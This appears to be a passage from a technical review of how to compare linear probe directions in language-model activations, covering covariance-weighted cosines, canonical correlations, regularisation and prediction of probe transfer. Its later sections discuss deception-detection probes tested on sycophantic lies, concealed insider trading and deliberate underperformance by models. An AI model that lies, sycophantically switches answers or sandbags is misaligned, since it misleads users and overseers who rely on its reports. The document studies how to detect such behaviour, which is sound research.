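The conversion comes from brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on recordings and want to know which regions carry the signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) discusses when researchers can interpret such models in terms of brain processes. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a classifier may give weight to a source with no relevant signal just to cancel noise, so the weights don't necessarily show where the signal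 is. In the three-coordinate example, the readout $(1, -1, 0)$ has a pattern proportional to $(1, 0, 0)$, which correctly leaves out the coordinate that carries only noise.

For Fisher's discriminant, the pattern is the mean difference itself. If two concepts have mean differences $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, their Fisher probes are $w_A = \Sigma^{-1}\delta_A$ and $w_B = \Sigma^{-1}\delta_B$. Then

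$$w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B = \delta_A^\top \Sigma^{-1}\, \Sigma\, \Sigma^{-1} \delta_B = \delta_A^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta_B .$$

The same cancellation applies to the lengths, so the angle between the probes under $\Sigma$ equals the angle between the displacements under $\Sigma^{-1}$. This holds only if the same covariance is used throughout, so it fails if each probe uses the covariance of its own dataset. For regularised probes, the two angles are only approximately equal.

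The probes $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ have patterns $(100, 5)$ and $(100, -5)$. The table gives the cosine for each choice of vectors and inner product.

| Vectors compared | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Readouts | $I$ | −0.92 |
| Readouts | $\Sigma$ | 0.60 |
| Readouts | $\Sigma^{-1}$ (the wrong weighting) | −0.999 |
| Patterns | $I$ | 0.995 |
| Patterns | $\Sigma^{-1}$ | 0.60 |

Weighting readouts by $\Sigma^{-1}$ is worse than not weighting them, since it makes two positively correlated scores look like exact opposites. Converting the probes to patterns and then using the dot product also fails, because multiplying by $\Sigma$ pulls any vector towards the directions with the most variance, which makes the patterns look almost identical.

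Real probes and their patterns differ about as much as this suggests. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median Euclidean cosine between a probe's weight vector and its pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the median between the pattern and the difference of class means was 0.99. The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Each probe was trained five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. The median cosine between the two least similar versions of the weights was 0.82 and 0.84 in the two models, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

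The patterns are stable partly because computing them involves multiplying by $\Sigma$, which also makes the two patterns in the table look alike. But the difference of class means was just as stable without that multiplication. This suggests that displacement directions are easier to estimate than readout directions, at least for these tasks.

### Canonical correlations between readout subspaces

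Several readouts for one concept span a readout subspace. Let the columns of $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the readouts for concepts A and B. Any vector in A's subspace has the form $W_A y$, and its score is a weighted sum of A's scores. To find the smallest angle between the two subspaces under $\Sigma$, we therefore look for the weighted sum of A's scores that correlates most strongly with a weighted sum of B's scores.

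This is the definition of the first canonical correlation, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936 to relate two groups of variables. Each later canonical correlation uses new weighted sums that must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Two scores are uncorrelated exactly when their readouts are perpendicular under $\Sigma$, so this requirement matches the perpendicularity condition in the definition of principal angles. The cosines of the principal angles under $\Sigma$ are therefore the canonical correlations between the two sets of scores.

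Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, derive both principal angles and canonical correlations from one theorem. Any two subspaces of an inner product space have orthonormal bases whose vectors pair off, so that each vector is orthogonal to every vector in the other basis except possibly its partner. In Euclidean space with the dot product, the inner products between partners are the cosines of the usual principal angles. For mean-zero random variables, with the average of $xy$ as the inner product of $x$ and $y$, they are the canonical correlations. The earlier eigenvalue formula for principal angles, with $G = \Sigma$, gives the squares of these correlations.

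If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are displacements, their Fisher probes are the columns of $\Sigma^{-1}A$ and $\Sigma^{-1}B$. The cosines of the principal angles between the two displacement subspaces under $\Sigma^{-1}$ are again the canonical correlations between the two sets of probe scores.

Canonical correlations can also compare scores from different layers, because the scores only have to come from the same inputs, not the same space. A later section covers this comparison.

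Each canonical correlation is a maximum, so small samples push it upwards. For two independent sets of 16 scores, random matrix theory predicts that the largest sample canonical correlation will be roughly 0.3 with 600 activations and about 0.08 with 10,000. If there are fewer activations than scores in the two sets combined, at least one canonical correlation is exactly 1, whatever the data.

### Which inputs should the covariance describe?

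The total covariance of a labelled dataset, unlike the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$, includes the gap between the classes. If a fraction $\pi$ of the inputs have the concept and $\delta$ is the difference of class means, then

$$\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \Sigma_W + \pi(1 - \pi)\,\delta\delta^\top .$$

The factor is $1/4$ for a balanced dataset but about $0.01$ for running text where the concept appears in 1% of inputs, so the gap adds about 1/25 as much to the covariance in running text.

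The extra term affects readouts and displacements in opposite ways. Consider two readouts that detect the same concept. Scale each so that its scores have variance 1 within each class. Let $\rho_W$ be the correlation between the scores within classes, and let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the gaps between the class means. The overall correlation is then

$$\frac{\rho_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,s_A s_B}{\sqrt{1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,s_A^2}\;\sqrt{1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,s_B^2}} .$$

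Probes are often judged by AUROC, the chance that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it. If the scores are Gaussian within each class, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about 3.3 within-class standard deviations between the class means. If two such probes have uncorrelated scores within each class, their scores have an overall correlation of 0.73 on balanced data, because both tend to be higher when the concept is present.

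To compare two displacements under $\Sigma^{-1}$, suppose $\Sigma_W = I$ and concepts A and B have displacements $\delta_A = (10, 0)$ and $\delta_B = (8, 6)$. On a dataset balanced for concept A, $\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \mathrm{diag}(26, 1)$. $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}^{-1}$ gives little weight to the first coordinate, which is where the two displacements agree. The table gives both angles under three covariances.

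| Covariance | Two detectors of one concept, under $\Sigma$ | Displacements $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, under $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class | 90° | 36.9° |
| Total, concept in 1% of inputs | 84.4° | 46.6° |
| Total, balanced classes | 43.1° | 75.3° |

The right covariance depends on the question. For readouts, the total covariance measures whether two probes rank inputs in the same order, including differences due to the label, while the within-class covariance measures whether they agree on inputs with the same label. For displacements, the within-class covariance is usually better, because the total covariance includes variation due to the concept itself, so weighting by its inverse discounts displacements along a strong concept.

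*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports two detectors that both separate fake inputs from real ones with an AUROC near 1, yet their Euclidean cosine is only 0.11, an angle of about 83°. By the calculation above, their scores could still correlate at 0.73 or more on balanced data, even if they were uncorrelated within each class. The paper describes detection as a family of directions, and weighting by the total covariance would measure much of what those directions share.

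Ying and colleagues want to predict how well a probe transfers to a test dataset, so they use that dataset's total covariance. When they switched to the within-class covariance, the $R^2$ of their prediction fell from 0.98 to 0.83. The next section covers these experiments.

A covariance computed on unrelated background text doesn't depend on either concept's dataset, so the same matrix can be used for many comparisons. But a readout's scores on such text may mostly reflect topic or sentence position, in which case the correlation between two readouts will reflect them too. The causal inner product, covered below, also uses a single matrix, but it is the covariance of the unembedding vectors.

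Whatever the choice, the angle also depends on which concepts occur together in the inputs. If 95% of the positive reviews in a dataset are about films and 95% of the negative ones are about restaurants, perfect detectors of sentiment and topic will have a correlation of 0.9 because of the dataset, not the model. Collecting equal numbers of inputs for every combination of the two concepts removes this source of correlation.

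### When there are fewer activations than dimensions

The weighting for readouts is easy to estimate because it doesn't require inverting the covariance matrix. It is enough to apply both probes to a few hundred activations and correlate their scores. With 600 independent activations, a correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.03, whether the activations have 10 coordinates or 10,000. The activations should be held out from probe training, since an overfitted probe separates its training data better than it separates new data.

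The weighting for displacements needs $\Sigma^{-1}$, which may not exist. The sample covariance of $n$ activations has nonzero variance in at most $n - 1$ independent directions, because subtracting the mean removes one. If $n - 1$ is smaller than the number of coordinates, the matrix has no inverse. Weather forecasting has the same problem. Bonte and Vannitsem (2026), in *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, work with sets of 50 forecasts in a space of 129,600 dimensions, so each sample covariance has nonzero variance in only 49 independent directions. They found that the subspace these directions span depends critically on the number of forecasts.

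The usual fix is a ridge, which adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance in every direction and uses $(\Sigma + \varepsilon I)^{-1}$. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a ridge to study why training a model on harmless reasoning problems can make it less safe. The paper tests whether the direction for better reasoning points away from the direction for safe behaviour in two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

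To find the safety direction, they followed each of 520 harmful prompts with a refusal and with a compliant answer, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token. The reasoning direction was the average difference between correct and incorrect solutions on four sets of mathematics and science problems. They computed the cosine between the two directions under $\Sigma^{-1}$ at every layer, to remove correlations caused by anisotropy. The cosine was negative from layer 10 onwards in the smaller model and from layer 4 onwards in the larger one, with an average size of about 0.13. They conclude that improvements in reasoning slightly but systematically reduce safety.

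They estimated the covariance from 600 activations, taken from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and added a ridge of 0.001. The two models' activations have 2,048 and 3,584 coordinates, so the sample covariance has zero variance in at least 1,449 directions of the smaller model (71%) and 2,985 of the larger (83%). In those directions, all the variance comes from the ridge.

To see what this does, split each displacement into its components $u_i$ along the $r$ directions with nonzero sample variance $\lambda_i$, and a remainder $u_0$ in the unsampled directions. Then

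$$u^\top (\Sigma + \varepsilon I)^{-1} v = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lambda_i + \varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,u_0^\top v_0 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, each unsampled direction has a weight of 1,000. If 1% of a unit vector's squared length lies in the unsampled directions, that part contributes 10 to the squared length under the ridge inner product. If the remaining 99% lies in directions with variance 1, it contributes about 1.

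The ridge $\varepsilon$ therefore determines what the cosine measures. The cosine approaches the Euclidean cosine between $u$ and $v$ when $\varepsilon$ is very large, and when $\varepsilon$ is very small it approaches the Euclidean cosine between $u_0$ and $v_0$, the parts of the displacements about which the 600 activations contain no information.

These remainders need not be small in this study, because the two directions and the covariance come from different prompts. The directions also come from the last token of a prompt with its answer, while the covariance comes from the last token of prompts alone. Zhu and colleagues note that the condition number stays below 400,000 at every layer, which they take to ensure numerical stability. That protects the result from rounding errors, but the result still depends on the arbitrary weight given to the unsampled directions.

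The negative cosines may still reflect a real effect. If the unsampled directions dominate, random vectors spread evenly over the space would have a typical cosine of about 0.03 in the smaller model and 0.02 in the larger. The reported average is several times larger. But real displacements are unlikely to be spread evenly over those directions, so a realistic chance level would also be higher. The consistent sign across layers is weaker evidence than it seems, since neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream.

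In the rest of the study, Zhu and colleagues use the ordinary dot product. They take it between the change in activation and the safety direction to test whether fine-tuning moves activations away from safety. The whitened cosine was negative in all the layers they selected. The dot product was also negative in all of these layers in the larger model, but its sign varied from layer to layer in the smaller one. A negative cosine under one inner product does not determine the sign under another.

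### What small eigenvalues do after inversion

Having more activations than dimensions makes the sample covariance invertible, but the smallest variances remain hard to estimate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are four times as many activations as dimensions. In high dimensions, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance then range from about 0.25 to 2.25, so the estimated inner product has a condition number of 9 instead of 1. The condition number is still 3.7 with ten times as many activations as dimensions, and 1.5 with a hundred times as many. Inverting the sample covariance gives the most weight to the directions whose variance it underestimates most.

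Even with a perfect estimate of the covariance, inverting it moves weight towards directions that the model barely uses. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) measured this in encoders that turn images or captions into vectors. They kept the leading $k$ principal directions, with $k$ set to the effective rank of the embeddings. For images in CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that matches images with text, $k$ was 95 out of 768 dimensions. These directions carried 66% of the average squared length after centring and 12% after whitening. Across the five combinations of model and input type they report, the share fell from 66–69% to 9–27%.

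The fall follows from algebra. Whitening gives every direction variance 1, so $k$ directions out of $d$ always carry $k/d$ of the average squared length. The experiments show that $k$ is small in real encoders and depends on the choice of inputs. For pictures of house numbers, one version of CLIP had an effective rank of 9 out of 512, which leaves 98% of the whitened squared length in the remaining directions. A covariance estimated from a narrow set of prompts could affect concept angles in the same way.

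These low-variance directions can carry useful information. Ahnouch and Elaachak also used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images unlike those in a reference set. In one test, the full distance had an AUROC of 0.895. The low-variance part alone had 0.896 and the leading directions alone had 0.414, which is worse than guessing, so the low-variance directions accounted for all of the distance's performance.

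Their evidence concerns the lengths of whole embeddings in image and image–text encoders, not angles between concepts in language models. A difference of means may lie mostly in high-variance directions, in which case whitening shifts less of its length into low-variance ones. It is easy to compute how much of a displacement's whitened squared length comes from low-variance directions, and a high share is a reason to check how well the data determine those variances.

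### Shrinkage, truncation and per-coordinate scaling

Methods for stabilising $\Sigma^{-1}$ differ mainly in how they treat directions with little or no sample variance. For example, the unit displacements $u = (0.995, 0.1)$ and $v = (0.995, -0.1)$ differ only in the second coordinate, where the sample variance is 0 but the true variance is 0.05. The sample variance along the first coordinate is 1.

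| Inner product | Weight on the second coordinate, relative to the first | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse of the true covariance | 20 | 0.66 |
| Euclidean | 1 | 0.98 |
| Ridge of 0.1 | 11 | 0.80 |
| Ridge of 0.001 | 1,001 | −0.82 |
| Truncation to the sampled directions | 0 | 1.00 |

The effect of a given ridge depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were ten times as long, every variance would be 100 times as large, and a ridge of 0.001 would have the effect that 0.00001 has now. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage avoids this by mixing the sample covariance with the identity matrix scaled by the average variance, in a proportion estimated from the data. But a few very large variances can raise the average so much that the method flattens real differences among the small ones. Any method that adds a multiple of the identity also loses the invariance of the exact $\Sigma^{-1}$ angle,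 because it mixes in some of the Euclidean inner product.

Truncation whitens within the top principal components and discards the rest. It is stable if the retained variances are well estimated, but it treats two displacements as identical if they differ only in the discarded directions. Those directions can contain the concept itself. In Holmström and colleagues' comparison of multilingual models, much of the information about a text's language lay outside the top components. Using a pseudo-inverse, a common substitute when $\Sigma$ has no inverse, is the same as truncation that keeps every direction with nonzero sample variance. It gives the unsampled directions no weight, whereas a tiny ridge gives them almost all of it.

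Standardising each coordinate needs only one variance per coordinate, so it works with a few hundred activations, but it ignores correlations between coordinates. Ying and colleagues tested how much this matters for readouts by comparing the fit of their transfer prediction under each method. On the truthfulness datasets, $R^2$ was 0.980 with the full covariance and 0.438 with the per-coordinate version. On a set of general language tasks, it was 0.936 with the full covariance and 0.002 with the per-coordinate version.

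Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage gave the same two values as the full covariance, 0.980 and 0.936. This agreement is less reassuring for displacements, which are weighted by $\Sigma^{-1}$. Each covariance was computed from fewer activations than the model's 8,192 coordinates, so the full matrix had no inverse. The readout weighting didn't need one, but under $\Sigma^{-1}$ the shrinkage would have determined the weight on every unsampled direction.

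To check the cosine between displacements, one can compute it with several ridges spaced by factors of ten, and again with the covariance estimated from each half of the activations. If its sign or rough size changes, the data do not determine the angle, and more activations will help more than a better choice of ridge.

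## Which angle predicts whether a probe transfers?

A probe transfers if it still detects its concept on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The covariance-weighted cosine between a probe and a second probe trained on the new dataset predicts transfer almost perfectly, while their Euclidean cosine predicts it much less well. This is good evidence about which inner product suits readout directions. It is weaker evidence about the model, because the weighted cosine depends on the same labels that define successful transfer.

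### Low Euclidean cosines and failed transfer

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to separate a language model's correct answers from its wrong ones on seven question-answering datasets, then tested each probe on the other six. Probes transferred fairly well among datasets of factual questions but mostly failed between factual questions, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a Euclidean cosine below 0.5, and the cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, so it explained 35% of the variation. They conclude that the probes fail because truthfulness directions are largely orthogonal across tasks.

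*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also interprets low cosines this way. It compares directions for correct answers on school science, biology and TruthfulQA in five models. Most of the cosines are below 0.17 in absolute value, and the paper describes the directions as occupying near-independent subspaces.

A probe with a low Euclidean cosine to a dataset's best probe can transfer to that dataset well or badly, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the concept moves activations by 3 units along the first of three coordinates, and the variances within each class are 1, 0.0001 and 1. The best probe uses only the first coordinate. Two probes from other datasets, $(1, 5, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 5)$, both have a Euclidean cosine of 0.20 with it.

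The usual measure of transfer is AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for chance, and below 0.5 for a probe that tends to rank inputs the wrong way round. If the scores are Gaussian, the probe $(1, 5, 0)$ has an AUROC of 0.98, because the second coordinate hardly varies and so its large weight adds little variation to the score. The probe $(1, 0, 5)$ has an AUROC of 0.66, because its large weight on the third coordinate adds variation unrelated to the concept. Under the inner product weighted by the covariance of the whole dataset, the two probes' cosines with the best probe are 0.9996 and 0.34.

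### Ten datasets of truth and lies

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, from February 2026, tested this on real probes in Llama-3.3-70B. It uses ten datasets:

- Five contain true and false claims, one each for definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics.
- One contains sycophantic lies. The model first answered a multiple-choice science question alone, then answered it again after a supposed expert had stated a preferred answer. A lie is a switch to the expert's answer.
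- One reverses what the user expects. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement defies the request and counts as the lie.
- Three are existing tests of deception, in which the model plays a role, hides insider trading or deliberately underperforms.

The probes were logistic regressions on activations at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the response. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for the five kinds of claim transferred well to one another, but they did little better than chance on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary claims, so it mostly ranked them backwards.

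A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each one. Failed transfer is therefore weaker evidence that the datasets have separate truth directions, since a shared direction can exist even if no probe trained on only one dataset finds it.

The paper then compared the AUROC of each transferred probe with its cosine to the probe trained on the target dataset. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine, which is weighted by the covariance of the target data, the appropriate weighting for a readout, explained 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$). A linear fit on the Euclidean cosine explained 56%.

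The Euclidean cosine does worse partly because a straight line was fitted to a curved relation. The squared rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs, was 0.75 for the Euclidean cosine and 0.95 for the Mahalanobis cosine. But the Euclidean cosine also fails to separate pairs with very different transfer. It was near zero for most pairs, including both definitions to empirical facts (AUROC 0.99) and sycophancy to definitions (AUROC 0.60).

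Raw cosines can also be unstable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 between the safety directions of a base model and its successor, depending on which part of the data is used to train the probes. The paper attributes this range to a few coordinates with very large values and does not interpret the raw cosines.

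### The same test across models, layers and concepts

The June 2026 follow-up by Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment in eight conditions with 24 datasets. Ten are the truth and lying datasets, six are for classifying gender from text, and eight are general language benchmarks on tasks such as sentiment, topic and common sense. The table gives the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit to AUROC in each condition.

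| Model, layer and datasets | Mahalanobis cosine | Euclidean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 20, truthfulness | 0.990 | 0.628 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 50, truthfulness | 0.963 | 0.422 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 65, truthfulness | 0.976 | 0.446 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
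| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

On the language benchmarks, the Euclidean cosine barely predicts whether a probe transfers. It does best on gender classification, where it still leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained.

The first row has the same model, layer and datasets as the first paper, but its Euclidean $R^2$ is 0.441 rather than 0.56. Neither paper explains the difference, but their protocols differ. The first paper used five-fold cross-validation, so each probe was trained on 80% of its dataset. The follow-up split each target dataset in half, used one half to train the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and measured AUROC on the other half.

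The smaller training sets may explain the drop, but neither paper tests this. A probe trained on fewer activations has noisier weights, which would mainly affect the Euclidean cosine, and the Mahalanobis cosine had an $R^2$ of 0.98 in both papers.

### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

Ying and colleagues also explain the result mathematically. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means in the target dataset, $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within each class, and $w$ a probe from another dataset. Assume the two classes are equally common and the probe's scores are Gaussian within each class.

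The first quantity they need is the probe's signal-to-noise ratio, the gap between the average scores of the two classes in units of the standard deviation within a class:

$$s = \frac{w^\top \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_W\, w}} .$$

To get the AUROC, draw one input from each class. The difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean $w^\top \delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top \Sigma_W\, w$. The chance that the input with the concept scores higher is therefore

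$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$.

The reference probe is Fisher's discriminant for the target dataset, $w^* = \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$. Its signal-to-noise ratio, $z = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta}$, is the largest of any probe and is called the Fisher distance between the classes.

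The cosine uses the total covariance, which for balanced classes is $\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \Sigma_W + \tfrac14 \delta\delta^\top$. Scale $w$ so that $w^\top \Sigma_W\, w = 1$, which makes $w^\top \delta = s$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
w^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w^* &= s\left(1 + \tfrac14 z^2\right), \\
w^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w &= 1 + \tfrac14 s^2, \\
w^{*\top} \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w^* &= z^2\left(1 + \tfrac14 z^2\right).
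\end{aligned}$$

Dividing the first by the square roots of the other two gives the closed form:

$$\cos_{\Sigma_{\text{tot}}}(w, w^*) = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac14 z^2}{1 + \tfrac14 s^2}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}} \quad \text{as } z \to \infty .$$

For balanced classes, $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ is the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the target labels, coded as 0 and 1. The closed form is this correlation divided by the same correlation for the reference probe, $z/\sqrt{4+z^2}$. When the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its correlation is close to 1, so the Mahalanobis cosine nearly equals the transferred probe's correlation.

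AUROC and the cosine are therefore both functions of $s$ that flatten as $s$ grows. Most of the flattening cancels when one is plotted against the other, so the curve is nearly straight. The table compares the exact AUROC with the curve's tangent at $s = 0$, which has slope $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.564$.

| $s$ | Mahalanobis cosine (large $z$) | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
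| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The line is accurate to within about 0.02 for cosines up to 0.9. Beyond that, AUROC cannot rise any further, so the curve bends. Ying and colleagues fitted slopes close to 0.564 in the eight conditions, most of them slightly below it.

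One line can fit many datasets only if the slope hardly depends on $z$. The slope at each $s$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1 + 4/z^2}$, which is within 0.5% of its limit once $z$ reaches 20. In their data, $z$ ranged from 22 to about 2,700.

These values probably overstate how well separated the classes are. Ying and colleagues computed $z$ on the training half of each dataset, which has at most about 2,000 activations, each with 3,584 to 8,192 coordinates. With fewer activations than coordinates, a direction can separate the training examples almost perfectly by chance.

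This overfitting helps the prediction. The closed form uses only means and covariances, so it holds exactly on the training half when computed from that half's sample values. When the reference probe fits its training labels almost perfectly, the cosine becomes a correlation with those labels, which makes the slopes equal. With unlimited data, the slope would be about 7% below the limit for a true Fisher distance of 5, and about 15% below it for a distance of 3.3. The points would scatter somewhat more, but the relation would still be close to linear.

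The Gaussian assumption seems less important. Of the score distributions checked, 73% had skewness between −0.5 and 0.5, and simulations with clearly non-Gaussian scores still gave a nearly straight line.

### Where the straight line breaks

Ying and colleagues identify four conditions under which the fit gets worse. With the within-class covariance, the fit drops to 0.83 because the cosine then equals $s/z$ exactly. It no longer flattens as $s$ grows, so it cannot cancel the flattening of AUROC. The denominator also varies by dataset, ranging from 88 to 478 across the truthfulness datasets at layer 33, so probes with the same AUROC can have quite different cosines.

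Difference-of-means probes reduce the $R^2$ to 0.79. The closed form requires a reference probe close to Fisher's discriminant, and a mean difference can be a poor readout. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. On new examples, a discriminant with a suitable ridge had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain mean difference had 0.60 to 0.89. Logistic regression is close enough to the discriminant on the datasets in the follow-up. Replacing it with the discriminant raises the $R^2$ on the language benchmarks from 0.936 to 0.982 and changes the $R^2$ in most other conditions by less than 0.02.

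A cosine of 1 only means that a probe is as good as the best probe for the target, which may itself perform poorly if the classes are weakly separated. If $z = 1$, the best possible AUROC is 0.76. On simulated datasets with Fisher distances from 0.1 to 2, the results for each distance fell on a separate straight line, but a single line fitted to all the results had an $R^2$ of 0.666.

Unbalanced classes change the cosine but not the AUROC, which compares one input from each class however common the classes are. If a fraction $\pi$ of the inputs have the concept, $\pi(1-\pi)$ replaces $\tfrac14$ in the closed form. A probe with $s = 2$ has an AUROC of 0.92 whether 50% or 1% of inputs have the concept, but its cosine with a near-perfect reference probe falls from 0.71 to 0.20. A simulation that mixed values of $\pi$ from 0.4% to 50% gave an $R^2$ of 0.84. This could matter for detecting deception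 in ordinary use, where lies may be rare.

The Euclidean cosine can also predict transfer in a special case. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses a probe that distinguishes squares from circles among red objects and is then applied to blue ones. The larger the Euclidean cosine between the mean differences for shape in the two colours, the better the probe separates the blue shapes. If the blue shapes also vary equally in every direction within each class, the Fisher probe points along the mean difference and $s$ equals $z$ times this cosine, so a larger cosine always means a higher AUROC. Activations in language models are far from meeting this condition.

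### What the cosine adds to the labels

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that computing the Mahalanobis cosine takes labelled data from the target dataset, both to train the reference probe and to estimate the covariance. Anyone with those labels can measure the transferred probe's AUROC directly. By the formula above, the cosine is already close to such a measurement, since it is almost the correlation between the probe's scores and the labels. Splitting the data into halves keeps the cosine and the AUROC from using the same examples, but both halves come from the same dataset.

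The $R^2$ of 0.98 is therefore close to a mathematical identity about readouts. It shows that the Euclidean cosine is the wrong measure for predicting transfer. But it doesn't explain why a probe for definitions works on empirical facts and fails on sycophancy, because the cosine that gives this fit is another measure of the same success or failure.

The first paper finds that probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction detect sycophantic lies better in base models than in the chat models made from them. In Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. The cosine similarity between probe directions was also higher in the base models, and the paper concludes that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of truth. Under the formula, AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.62 imply Mahalanobis cosines of about 0.41 and 0.21, so a covariance-weighted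 similarity would not be separate evidence for the AUROC result.

The cosine would be more informative if the reference probe did not need target labels. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the reference direction with an unsupervised method. The cosine would then give a prediction of transfer that could turn out to be wrong.

### Similar readouts and shared mechanisms

A high Mahalanobis cosine means that two probes give similar scores on the target inputs. The model may still use different internal mechanisms to produce what they detect, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers some evidence that this can happen.

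To find domain-general directions, the paper trained a probe on all its truth datasets together, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. It then trained probes on single datasets, using the remaining activations, to find domain-specific directions. These were accurate on their own dataset and mostly near chance on others.

It then steered Llama-3.1-8B with both kinds of direction while the model answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much steering changed the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, while the domain-general direction, which had transferred best as a readout, lowered it by 0.07.

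These effects are small, and there are at least two other explanations. First, factual questions resemble the data behind many of the domain-specific directions, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction made answers even worse. Second, all the steering directions were readout directions used to shift activations. Sadeghi and Becker found that, for truthfulness, the best probe direction changed answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. Steering along the mean differences would be a fairer test of whether the datasets share a mechanism.

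Sadeghi and Becker also compared readouts and displacements across models. They fitted linear maps between the activations of three models on neutral text, then used the maps to transfer probes and mean differences from one model to another. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept a smaller share than the probes did. Imperfect maps may explain part of this gap, and nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the paper's own criteria. Still, the gap suggests that directions for detecting a concept transfer between models better than directions for changing it.

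### Subspaces of several dimensions

All the results so far concern single directions. Two subspaces have several principal angles, whose cosines under $\Sigma$ are the canonical correlations between their scores. These angles can predict a different kind of transfer, because they ignore how each subspace's directions are labelled. Suppose two probes for months read the same plane of activation space, but every month is shifted by three places, so January in one dataset lies where April lies in the other. Every principal angle is 0° under every inner product, but the first probe, applied unchanged to the second dataset, gets every month wrong.

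Principal angles could at best predict how well a probe performs after refitting, which means training a new probe on the target dataset inside the subspace from another dataset and testing it on held-out examples. To extend the result of Ying and colleagues, a study would have to show that canonical correlations predict this performance better than Euclidean principal angles and random subspaces of the same size do. The reference subspace should not come from the labels that define success, or the result would again be nearly a mathematical identity. A claim about mechanism would also need an intervention, like the copying experiment for months and sums.

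Some of this work has already been done. Azizian and colleagues ran a refitting test, which doesn't rely on any angle, by training a probe for each dataset using only combinations of the probes from the other six. These probes performed worse than unrestricted ones, which supports their view that the datasets need different directions.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, come closest to studying subspace transfer. They trained deception probes on role-playing data from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. A search guided by labels from the target data found 8 to 15 principal components of the role-playing activations that were enough for good transfer. Using only these components instead of all the activations raised the probe's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports about insider trading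 and from 0.606 to 0.832 on deliberate underperformance.

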